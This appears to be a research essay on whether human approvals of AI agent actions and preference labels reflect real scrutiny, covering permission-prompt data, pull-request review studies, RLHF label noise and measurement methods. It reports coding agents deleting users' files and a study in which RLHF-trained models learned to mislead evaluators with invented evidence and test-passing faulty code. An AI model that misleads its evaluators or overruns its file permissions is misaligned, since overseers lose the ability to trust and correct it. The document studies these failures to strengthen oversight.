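A plan is written in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they asked for. Many of Salerno's interviewees said they judge requests this way. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans and side-by-side views of file changes as the most informative things an approver can see, and the one-line raw command, the most common kind of prompt, as the least informative. A plan also arrives before the agent has done much work, so little is lost by sending it back. Permission prompts interrupt people during other work, dozens or hundreds of times a day by Anthropic's estimate.

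The gap between the 39% and 3% rejection rates still exaggerates the difference in scrutiny. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists three ways to approve a plan and one way to send it back, which is to keep planning, so a user who merely wants a change will probably choose it. Users also have to switch planning on or ask for it, and they may do so mainly for work they care about. An approved plan is probably better evidence of scrutiny than an approved command, but the rejection rates don't show how much better. Testing that would require planting errors in plans.

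Many users have stopped answering prompts one by one. As of June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain typed commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow every command that starts a language interpreter such as Python. In practice the second permission is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python script can do almost anything on the machine. 62% had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

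Users who stop approving each of an agent's actions may still be supervising it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows with experience. But an Anthropic study reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, but their approval records would look the same if they weren't watching.

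Another group in Yan's study showed the opposite pattern. These participants could set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. As laypeople supervising one short simulated day, they had less reason to write broad rules than programmers who face hundreds of prompts. Being asked did not protect them much, since they approved two thirds of the out-of-task actions the agent asked about. Of the 148 out-of-task actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had explicit approval and 15 ran automatically.

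### Reviewers who approve more over time

*Habituation at the Gate* covers 400 people on the code-sharing site GitHub who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents during the first seven months of 2025. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews, each of which was an approval, a request for changes or a comment without a verdict.

The researchers divided the reviews into ten groups, ordered by how many reviews the reviewer had already done. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines of code also fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

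The busiest reviewers may account for most of the last group, so some of that rise may reflect who was reviewing. Comparing each person's earlier and later reviews avoids this problem and gives a smaller increase, from 30.5% to 36.6% on average. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change.

For comparison, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of pull requests written by people in the same projects. In January reviewers approved 37.8% of people's pull requests and 30.7% of agents'. The approval rate for people's code had fallen to 29.1% by June, while the rate for agents' code had risen to 41.7% by July. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient toward everyone.

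*Habituation at the Gate* considers three explanations for the rise in approvals: reviewers learned that the agents deserved more trust, a growing backlog pushed them to approve, or they stopped looking closely. The researchers lean toward inattention, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers who had only come to trust the agents more would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly.

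However, the number of comments depends on the code as well as on the reviewer. Suppose an average pull request contains two faults and a reviewer finds half of them, leaving one comment. Comments will fall by 22% if the agents make 22% fewer mistakes, or if the agents don't improve and the reviewer finds only 39% of the faults. In the first case approvals also rise because the code has fewer faults, so the correlation appears even though reviewers look just as closely as before.

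The study's other checks also can't show whether the reviewers changed or the code got better. Pull requests did not get smaller, but a pull request can stay the same size and contain fewer bugs. Reviewers who worked with several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, which is equally consistent with a change in the reviewers and with better code, since all of the agents received updates that year. The comparison with people's code is the most useful part of the study, but it only rules out reviewers becoming more lenient toward all code. Approval of agents' and people's code would also diverge if the agents improved, or if teams gave agents the easy jobs and kept the hard ones. An analysis meant to separate experience from the passage of time found that only experience mattered, but the two are hard to separate because a person's fiftieth review always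 comes later than their fifth.

A growing backlog is the explanation with the least support. The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that figure includes time when nobody had the code open, and slower reviews were barely more likely to end in approval.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure the quality of the agents' code. One possible measure is the share of approved pull requests that later had to be fixed or reverted. If that share stayed level or fell while approvals rose, the reviewers' trust was probably deserved. For now, a reviewer's approvals from late in the period can't be treated as equivalent to their early ones, and nobody knows which are better evidence of sound code.

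### Approvals behind damaged files

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) first collected 290 public reports, dated between February 2024 and March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, such as a wiped drive, and the others described attacks or weaknesses.

The user's review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the user's files. Six reports involved both problems.

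Automatic approval can stay on after the task it was meant for. One person switched off the deletion protection in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, so that the agent could delete duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Turning off the protection was sensible for the duplicates, but it also let the agent delete everything else.

Even a careful reader may not be able to tell from an approval prompt what they are approving. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code setup.py contains. In another example, OpenAI's programming agent Codex had to replace one word in one file. It showed the user a dense shell script and offered to stop asking for approval of "sed -i", a command that rewrites files in place. A user who checked that edit and accepted the offer would have allowed similar edits to other files without seeing them.

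Public reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because few people post about sessions that went well. The user's review also wasn't the most common factor in these reports. The AI model's mistakes contributed to 168 of them, and failures in the software that runs its commands contributed to 218. But the reports do show that a user can read a prompt attentively without examining the action.

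### Four approvals, one logged decision

Suppose an agent in an interactive Claude Code session tries to run "python3 setup.py". The table shows how four different histories of that command would appear in the log, according to Anthropic's documentation.

| What happened | decision | source |
|---|---|---|
| A saved rule allows all Python commands, so no prompt appears | accept | config |
| The user clicks yes without reading | accept | user_temporary |
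| The user opens setup.py, reads it and clicks yes | accept | user_temporary |
| The user clicks yes and "don't ask again" | accept | user_permanent |

*Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar record in Codex, which logs each decision as approved, denied or aborted and notes whether the configuration or the user decided.

An auditor who counts every "accept" as human approval will include many actions that no person saw. Filtering by source removes those actions, but the second and third rows remain identical, even though only one of the two users knew what the command would do. A user can also think hard and still approve the wrong thing. One of Salerno's interviewees described approving an action and then watching the agent do something other than what they expected.

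Discarding every automatic approval would be a mistake too. A developer may have thought carefully before letting an agent run a code formatter without asking, and that decision can reasonably cover thousands of later runs. A rule that someone saved just to stop the prompts shouldn't count as scrutiny of the runs it allows. To tell the two apart, an auditor would have to trace each automatic approval to the rule that allowed it, which Claude Code's log doesn't identify, and then find out who made the rule and what they had examined.

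## Labels and preferences used to train models

Preference labels are harder to judge than approvals of dangerous commands. Anyone who approves a command that wipes a customer database has made a mistake, but one labeler can prefer the shorter of two answers and another the longer one without either being wrong. A label can be poor training data because the labeler was careless, had no opinion but was required to pick, or didn't have enough time for a hard question, and the stored label doesn't record whether any of these happened.

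### Labelers who did not notice a swapped choice

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that somebody has replaced your choice with the option you rejected. Psychologists demonstrated it in 2005 with photographs of faces. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for it in preference labeling.

Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants. Each participant saw 20 pairs of AI answers from a public Anthropic dataset and picked the better answer in each pair. After ten of the picks, Wu showed the participant a single answer on a new page, said they had picked it as the better one, and asked them to explain why. On four of those ten pages, the answer was the one they had rejected. The pages didn't show the other answer or any label such as "A" or "B", so participants could rely only on memory.

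Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and all 18 objections came from eleven people. Nine others let all four of their swaps pass but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some participants may have noticed the swaps and decided not to object.

AI models, with some manual checking, compared each written explanation with the two answers.

| What the explanation matched | Swaps | Share |
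|---|---|---|
| Neither, because the participant objected to the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| The answer the participant had picked | 69 | 34.5% |
| The answer the participant had rejected | 42 | 21.0% |
| Neither, because it was too vague ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

Participants did not object to 91% of the swaps, but this figure is not an error rate for labels. Wu made each swap after the participant had chosen. Nobody makes such swaps in ordinary labeling, so the original choice goes into the training data. Wu argues that labelers who notice a swap and stay silent corrupt the training signal as much as those who don't notice, but that would be true only if the swapped choice replaced the original in the dataset.

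The experiment is better evidence of how firmly people hold their preferences. In 42 cases, a participant praised specific merits of an answer they had rejected moments earlier. Someone with a preference that weak could easily choose differently a week later, but Wu didn't test this directly by asking anyone to choose again.

It is weak evidence of how carefully people made the first choice. A labeler can read two answers closely, find them about equally good, pick one and then forget which. In the 69 cases where the explanation matched the original pick, the participant had evidently read at least that answer.

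The results also weaken the case for a reasons field, which AWS recommends for approval logs. Participants' explanations of swapped choices were as long as those of real choices and took about as much time to write. An auditor would have found a plausible reason next to nearly every swapped choice.

### How many wrong labels a reward model tolerates

Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. To test how much wrong labels matter, Wu reversed a random share of the labels on 160,800 pairs from the same dataset, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on them. Both models are very small by current standards.

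Training adjusts a reward model's scores to make this quantity as small as possible, on average over all pairs:

−log σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ is the score of the answer the labeler preferred, r₂ is the score of the other answer, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference r₁ − r₂ is the reward margin. Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score.

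Accuracy fell only slightly at first. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average margin shrank much faster. The smaller model's margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%.

A simple example shows why label errors can affect the margin between two answers' scores much more than they affect accuracy. Suppose 90% of labelers prefer answer A to answer B. The best margin is then ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If 16.3% of the labels are reversed at random, A appears to win only 77% of the time, and the best margin falls to about 1.2. But A still scores higher than B, and will until half the labels are reversed, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would see little change.

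Smaller margins aren't necessarily harmful, because the scale of reward scores is arbitrary. To check for harm, Wu had another AI model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to select the best one. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less this selection improved the answers, and at 50% it didn't improve them at all. Yet every reward model gave its own selections higher scores when there were more answers to choose from. The size of the harm is uncertain because Wu measured quality with the reward model trained on unaltered labels, 10–15% of which were already noise by Wu's estimate.

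If careless picks are random, half of them still match the original label. About a third of all picks would therefore have to be careless to reverse 16.3% of the labels, and about two thirds to reverse 32.6%.

The effect of label errors also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Wu again reversed 30% of the labels, this time on either the pairs with the smallest margins (close calls) or those with the largest (easy pairs). Errors on close calls nearly eliminated the margin in both models, while errors on easy pairs left it largely intact. With errors on close calls, the smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from a model trained on unaltered labels, compared with 23% with errors on easy pairs. This is surprising because a wrong label on an easy pair should conflict more with the rest of the data, and the experiment needs repeating on other datasets.

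If this holds, it limits how much a record of scrutiny can help with training data. A labeler who clicks at random gets easy pairs and close calls wrong equally often, but a careful labeler errs mostly on close calls, where errors do the most damage. Those wrong labels would carry a high scrutiny score.

### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether labels express preferences at all in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's labels, usually through a reward model. The paper divides labelers' responses into four kinds. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated AI answers from 1 to 100. In each, one person gave different scores to identical exchanges.

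| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion, only a wish to complete the task | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task, or careless reading | A faulty reply that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 |
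| Genuine preference | A real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

The researchers propose four consistency checks. A developer can ask the same question again later, reword it, change the order of the answers, or compare a person's answers to different questions about the same value. None of these checks reveals that two people understand a word such as "helpful" differently, because each person may apply their own meaning consistently.

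An analysis of PRISM found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. It classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings and don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

The classification also depended on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have an opinion about the exchange. They counted every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude. But most people can tell that "Hi there! How can I help you today?" is a good reply to "Hello", so a person who gives it 10 out of 100 may not have been paying attention. The researchers can't distinguish inattention from a missing opinion using the scores alone.

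Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently. The other dataset they use, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), supports this claim better than PRISM does. It has 100 Prolific participants' ratings of the same 150 requests to an AI, each scored for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that they judged to differ only in wording.

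| Subject of both requests | Average ratings | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

Two ratings chosen at random would be more than 30 points apart 49% of the time, so the 5% for the Goldman Sachs pair suggests that at most about one participant in ten was rating at random. Those people would account for only about 5 of the 24 percentage points for the reactor pair. The wording also shifted the average rating of the reactor requests by 15 points, which random clicking wouldn't do. But three pairs are a small sample, and this calculation misses anyone who carelessly left the slider in the same place every time.

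The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy, and compared the spread of each annotator's ratings within a theme with the spread of random sets of that annotator's ratings. They then simulated panels of five drawn from all annotators, the more consistent half, or the less consistent half. A prompt counted as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50.

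The paper's appendix gives a lower figure for filtering than the headline one. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did, compared with panels drawn from everyone. The headline figure seems to add these two results, which total 28 prompts (18.7%). The paper also reports that filtering shifts average ratings by 13 points, but this is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

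The more consistent half may not be more careful. Someone who rates a mild privacy question 20 and a serious one 90 has a wider spread of scores within the theme than someone who rates both 90, but may have read the questions more closely. Li and colleagues also chose many borderline requests, whose verdicts change easily. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained model.

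But filtering would change whose views the model learns, because the more consistent raters judged requests more harmful on average. Some of the disagreement in this dataset probably reflects real differences of opinion. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. Such traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. But AI safety models predicted ratings better when the researchers tailored them to individual raters, which would be hard to explain if raters disagreed only through carelessness.

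### Inattention and chatbot use among paid workers

Many labelers and survey participants work for small fixed payments, so they earn more per hour by finishing faster. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid $1.25 for a five-minute survey and note that some people with no other reward may rush through it regardless of what they answer.

The amount of unusable work varies widely. In a language-labeling task, *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports that the researchers had to disregard 23 of 41 crowdworkers for inattentiveness and poor work. The researchers still had to pay everyone, which raised the cost of 100 usable labels from $41 to $93. The legal study *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) recruited about 500 people on Prolific and kept 465 after an attention check.

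A typical attention check is an instruction to select a particular option, so passing it shows only that the participant read that line. Chatbots can pass such checks too. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a test in which 98% of Prolific participants and 17% of AI agents passed a video check. Passing the video check is good evidence that a person was present, but it doesn't show that the person read the items carefully.

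Workers can also ask a chatbot to do the task. In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, had done so when asked to summarize texts. In their July and August 2025 surveys, Xu and Malkin suspected fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific, but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk, of using chatbots. They inferred this from signs such as pasted text and couldn't confirm it.

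Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed chatbot use more directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly with 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, they used it for only 1% of submissions, and that share didn't rise over time. Just 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

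The true share for these workers may be higher, because about three quarters of the people who shared their histories also used other AI services, which the researchers couldn't see. Still, the 2023 estimate is a poor guide to Prolific today, because it came from a different platform and from a writing task, the kind of work people are tempted to do with a chatbot. But workers also use AI for simple labels, since 53% of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers.

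Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of chatbot-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. If we count chatbot use as the fault, they caught 0.4% of faulty submissions and wrongly rejected 0.3% of the rest, so an approval gave almost no evidence of whether a chatbot had helped. Some researchers may not have minded chatbot use, but researchers also approved all 60 submissions in which the worker had used ChatGPT against explicit instructions. Many researchers nonetheless use a worker's past approvals to judge quality. Xu and Malkin, for example, admitted only people with approval rates above 98%, including those on Mechanical Turk.

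When a chatbot supplies a label, a developer who paid for a human preference has not received one, even though the label may be more accurate than a hurried person's. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of the 44 who had seen chatbot-written answers, 25 had excluded them, 12 had kept them with a flag and 6 had kept them without any special treatment. A flag lets later users of the data decide whether a suspected chatbot answer matters for their purpose.

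### Careful evaluators who approved wrong answers

People can give bad labels on hard questions even when they try to get them right. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 people to check AI answers to questions about long passages and 10 students to check AI-written programs. They allowed three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program, and paid more for correct decisions. Each group judged output from a model before and after it was trained with rewards meant to resemble human judgments.

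| Task and source of the rewards | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preference labels | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple automated tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes harder to spot. For example, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

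The evaluators spent at least as much time checking answers after training as before. They used the full three minutes on questions both times, though most people would need around a quarter of an hour to read the passages, which had about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Their average time on programs rose from 540 to 558 seconds, so a log of time spent would have shown slightly more scrutiny, even though their catch rate for programs fell from 70% to 52%.

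In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the training. In roughly 86–88% of cases, the software had cut the passage too short for the model to work out the answer. The reward models were never given the passages, so they could reward an answer only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer model in one of the three settings, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

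They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, so Wen's figures still show that people who are trying hard can approve many persuasive wrong answers under time pressure. But the figures are weak evidence that ordinary training makes models this misleading.

### What a scrutiny field would miss

The table sets out how a developer might tell inattention from the other causes of unreliable labels.

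| Cause | If the same person answers again | If other people answer | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | The answer may change, even on easy items | Attentive people agree on easy items | Discount the label or collect it again |
| No opinion | The answer may change, especially with new wording | Answers scatter or follow the wording | Offer a "no preference" option |
| Real disagreement | The answer stays much the same | Others consistently give different answers | Keep both views |
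| Difficulty | The same mistake may recur | Others may make the same mistake | Provide more time, better tools or experts |

A scrutiny field based on a labeler's behavior, such as how long a pair of answers was on the screen, can help only with inattention. If a developer gives high-scrutiny labels more weight in training, random clicks will affect the model less. But this weighting will still give full weight to a careful labeler's arbitrary choice between two equally good answers, and to a mistake that a careful labeler had no realistic chance of avoiding.

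Repeating questions would catch some of what the field misses. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each labeler 5–8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. The repeats would reveal labelers whose answers keep changing, but the developer would still have to find out whether those people weren't paying attention or had no opinion.

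## Measuring scrutiny: time, traces and planted errors

A company that wants to record how much scrutiny each approval received can ask reviewers what they examined, which gives declared scrutiny. It can log what they did on the screen, which gives observed scrutiny. Or it can plant errors for them to catch, which gives tested scrutiny. Only testing measures the catch rate directly, but declarations and logs cost far less and can cover every approval.

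### What reviewers declare

The easiest measure to collect is a field on the approval form, such as a checkbox, a rating of how closely the reviewer looked, or a box for reasons. But people tend to overstate their diligence, as Salerno's survey suggested, and Wu's participants wrote plausible reasons for choices they had never made.

A declaration is more believable when it makes the reviewer look less diligent. Someone who ticks "I read the summary but not the code" has little reason to lie, and an auditor can send that approval for a second look. Specific claims are also more useful than general ones, because an auditor can check "I ran the tests" against the test server's log but can't check "I reviewed this carefully" against any log. Declarations can cover work that the software doesn't record, such as a phone call to the colleague who wrote the code.

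### Time in the queue and time on the screen

Dwell time is how long the reviewer had an item open before deciding. Many systems record only the time from the item's arrival to the decision, which includes the wait in the queue. In the pull-request data behind *Habituation at the Gate*, that figure more than tripled while comments fell. An auditor who mistook it for dwell time would conclude that reviewers had become far more thorough.

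Meta (2022) described separate measures for waiting and reviewing. "Time In Review" is how long a code change waits for a reviewer to act, and "Eyeball Time" is how long reviewers spend looking at it. The company wanted to shorten the wait without encouraging rubber-stamping, so it watched Eyeball Time for any drop. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports a 35% shorter "wall time" for changes that an automated reviewer handled. Wall time combines waiting and reviewing, so it doesn't show how long anybody spent looking at the changes.

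Incident reports have the same gap. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run after two and a half hours. These times show how fast the company responded, but the reviewer could have started promptly and still read very little.

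Real dwell time is most useful for ruling out a proper review. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, the average review time at Cigna. A long dwell time proves much less, because the reviewer may have left the window open during lunch. Software can stop the clock when the window is in the background or the mouse is still, but it would then miss some of the time people spend reading without touching anything.

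Time is a fairly good measure of scrutiny in colonoscopy, where doctors inspect the lining of the bowel as they withdraw the scope. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* cites an analysis in which each extra minute of inspection was associated with a 3.6% higher adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds a growth that could turn into cancer. Professional societies long recommended at least six minutes, and US guidelines raised the figure to an average of eight in 2024, according to *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*.

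The eight-minute benchmark applies to a doctor's average over normal examinations. Including examinations in which growths were removed would make doctors who found more appear to inspect more slowly, because removal takes time. Colonoscopies also vary much less than code changes, which range from one line to several thousand.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a formula from search theory to relate checking time to the chance of finding a fault:

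catch rate = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here V is the time spent checking and κ is the average time it takes to find a fault if there is one. If κ is five minutes, a five-minute check catches 63% of faults and a ten-minute check catches 86%. On harder items, where κ is 20 minutes, a five-minute check catches only 22%. We therefore can't work out the catch rate from a log that records V unless we also have an estimate of κ.

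In this model, even a good reviewer should speed up when the agent improves. Suppose κ is five minutes, and a fault takes ten minutes to fix if the reviewer finds it but wastes ten hours if the reviewer misses it. The best checking time is 12.3 minutes per item if 10% of items are faulty, but only 4.3 minutes if 2% are. The reviewer's dwell time drops by almost two thirds, yet about 0.85% of all items get through with a fault in both cases.

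### Why equal times can hide unequal care

Psychologists often describe timed choices with the drift-diffusion model. It treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence that starts at zero and rises or falls as the person takes in more. The person gives one answer when the total reaches +b and the other when it reaches −b. The threshold b represents caution, because a higher threshold requires more evidence. The drift rate v is the average speed at which the total moves toward the right answer, and it depends on how clear the item is and how well the person understands it.

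With the noise set to a standard size, the model gives

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

mean time = (b/v) · tanh(bv)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 toward 1 as bv grows. Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give equivalent formulas. The table applies them to two levels of caution and two kinds of item, with time in arbitrary units.

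| Reviewer and item | b | v | Mean time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, clear item | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 99.97% |
| Hasty, clear item | 1 | 2 | 0.48 | 98% |
| Cautious, unclear item | 2 | 0.5 | 3.05 | 88% |
| Hasty, unclear item | 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 73% |

The cautious reviewer with a clear item and the hasty reviewer with an unclear one take almost the same time, 1.00 and 0.92 units, but the cautious reviewer is nearly always right and the hasty one is wrong more than a quarter of the time. The longest reviews in the table are also less accurate than the shortest ones, because their items are harder. Time is a better guide to scrutiny when the items are similar, since the cautious reviewer takes longer and makes fewer mistakes on either kind of item.

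Even then, only averages are informative. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) note in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the choice and the time it takes are independent once b and v are fixed. So if a reviewer's caution (b) and the clarity of the items (v) stay the same, a slow decision is no more likely to be right than a quick one.

Echenique and colleagues want to use response times in training. They interpret a short response time as a sign of a strong preference, but an auditor might suspect carelessness. The standard preference datasets don't record response times, so researchers can't use these datasets to test which interpretation fits better.

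The model can also describe a reflexive click. A reviewer who expects every item to be fine starts with the total close to "approve", so a little evidence, or just noise, is enough to reach it. In the next table, b and v are both 1, and the biased reviewer starts nine tenths of the way from the midpoint to "approve".

| Starting point | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Mean time on a sound item |
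|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 88% | 12% | 0.76 |
| Close to "approve" | 18% | 0.4% | 0.09 |

If 2% of items are faulty, 0.28% of the unbiased reviewer's approvals are faulty, compared with 1.64% of the biased reviewer's. The two reviewers understand the items equally well and have the same thresholds, but the biased one starts out almost convinced that each item should be approved. The biased reviewer also takes nearly 90% less time on average, so a sharp drop in a reviewer's times on similar items is a reason to investigate.

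These figures only illustrate the problem. Psychologists use the model for quick judgments, such as whether a screen has more white or black pixels, but someone who reads a pull request file by file doesn't decide in a single smooth process.

### Files opened, tests run and comments left

Software can log which files a reviewer opened, how far they scrolled, whether they ran the tests and what they wrote. These traces are most convincing as evidence of what a reviewer didn't do. If a command runs a file and the log doesn't show the reviewer opening it, they probably didn't know what the command would do, though they may have read the file in another program. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cautions that counts of comments and participants may not reflect how deep a review was, and that they miss reviews that happen elsewhere.

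Comments are the easiest trace to count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company as it tried to speed up software development with AI. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Substantive reviews fell from about 39% of all pull requests to 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed near 50%. Among the pull requests that people reviewed, the substantive share fell from about 44% to 31%.

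Despite this apparent decline in scrutiny, the researchers found no sudden drop in quality after the code was merged. They looked at reversals and follow-up fixes, which should increase if reviews become more lenient. One possible reason is that automated AI reviews, which had spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, caught faults that people used to point out. A reviewer may also approve without comment after reading every line and finding nothing to add.

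Traces work better when a task consists of separate checks. Lijo had an AI model review short business briefs, each with nine figures that it could compare with company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. In this case, the number of figures checked was a good measure of scrutiny. A log of which filings a human reviewer opened would be a rougher measure, because a reviewer can open a filing without comparing the numbers.

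### Reviewing the same item twice

A company can show an item to the same reviewer again or to a second reviewer. Ghafouri and colleagues proposed repeats for labels, where they are useful. For approvals, simple agreement is a poor measure of scrutiny, because people approve nearly everything. A reviewer who always clicks yes will agree with their earlier decisions every time, and two reviewers who each reject a random 2% of items will agree on about 96% of them.

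Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two random reviewers would score about 0, and two who always agreed while rejecting some items would score 1. But two reviewers who miss the same faults can also score high.

Comparing the faults two people find is more informative. Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 real faults in a set of items and the second finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The first reviewer found 20 of the second's 30 faults, which suggests a catch rate of about 67%. The second found 20 of the first's 40, or 50%. Together these rates imply about 60 faults, including 10 that both missed.

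The method, which ecologists also use to estimate the size of animal populations, assumes that a fault missed by one reviewer is no harder than average for the other to catch. Both are likely to miss the subtle faults, so the true catch rates are probably lower than the estimates. The second reviewer also must not know what the first decided, which is why Lijo's proposal for measuring the quality of AI-assisted work relies on blind audits.

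### Planted errors at airports and in review queues

Airports have the most developed system of planted errors. Their X-ray machines occasionally insert a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. The system gives screeners feedback and records whether they reported the item. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

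*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found an average catch rate of 88% at one European airport. Earlier studies reported about 80% and 90%. These rates are far higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, though airport screeners are trained specialists who know the system will test them.

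Some of the planted images are easy to recognize as fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, they found that 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. If screeners caught all of those, they would have caught 54 of every 66 realistic images, or 82%, so the recognizable ones would raise the overall detection rate by at most six points. The larger risk may be that screeners learn to look for signs of a fake instead of for weapons.

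Crowdsourcing companies use gold questions, items whose correct answers they already know. If there are two options, someone who answers 60% of the questions properly and guesses the rest would be expected to score 80%. Gold questions need a clear right answer, so they mostly test attention on easy items and reveal little about close calls, where wrong labels did the most damage in Wu's experiment.

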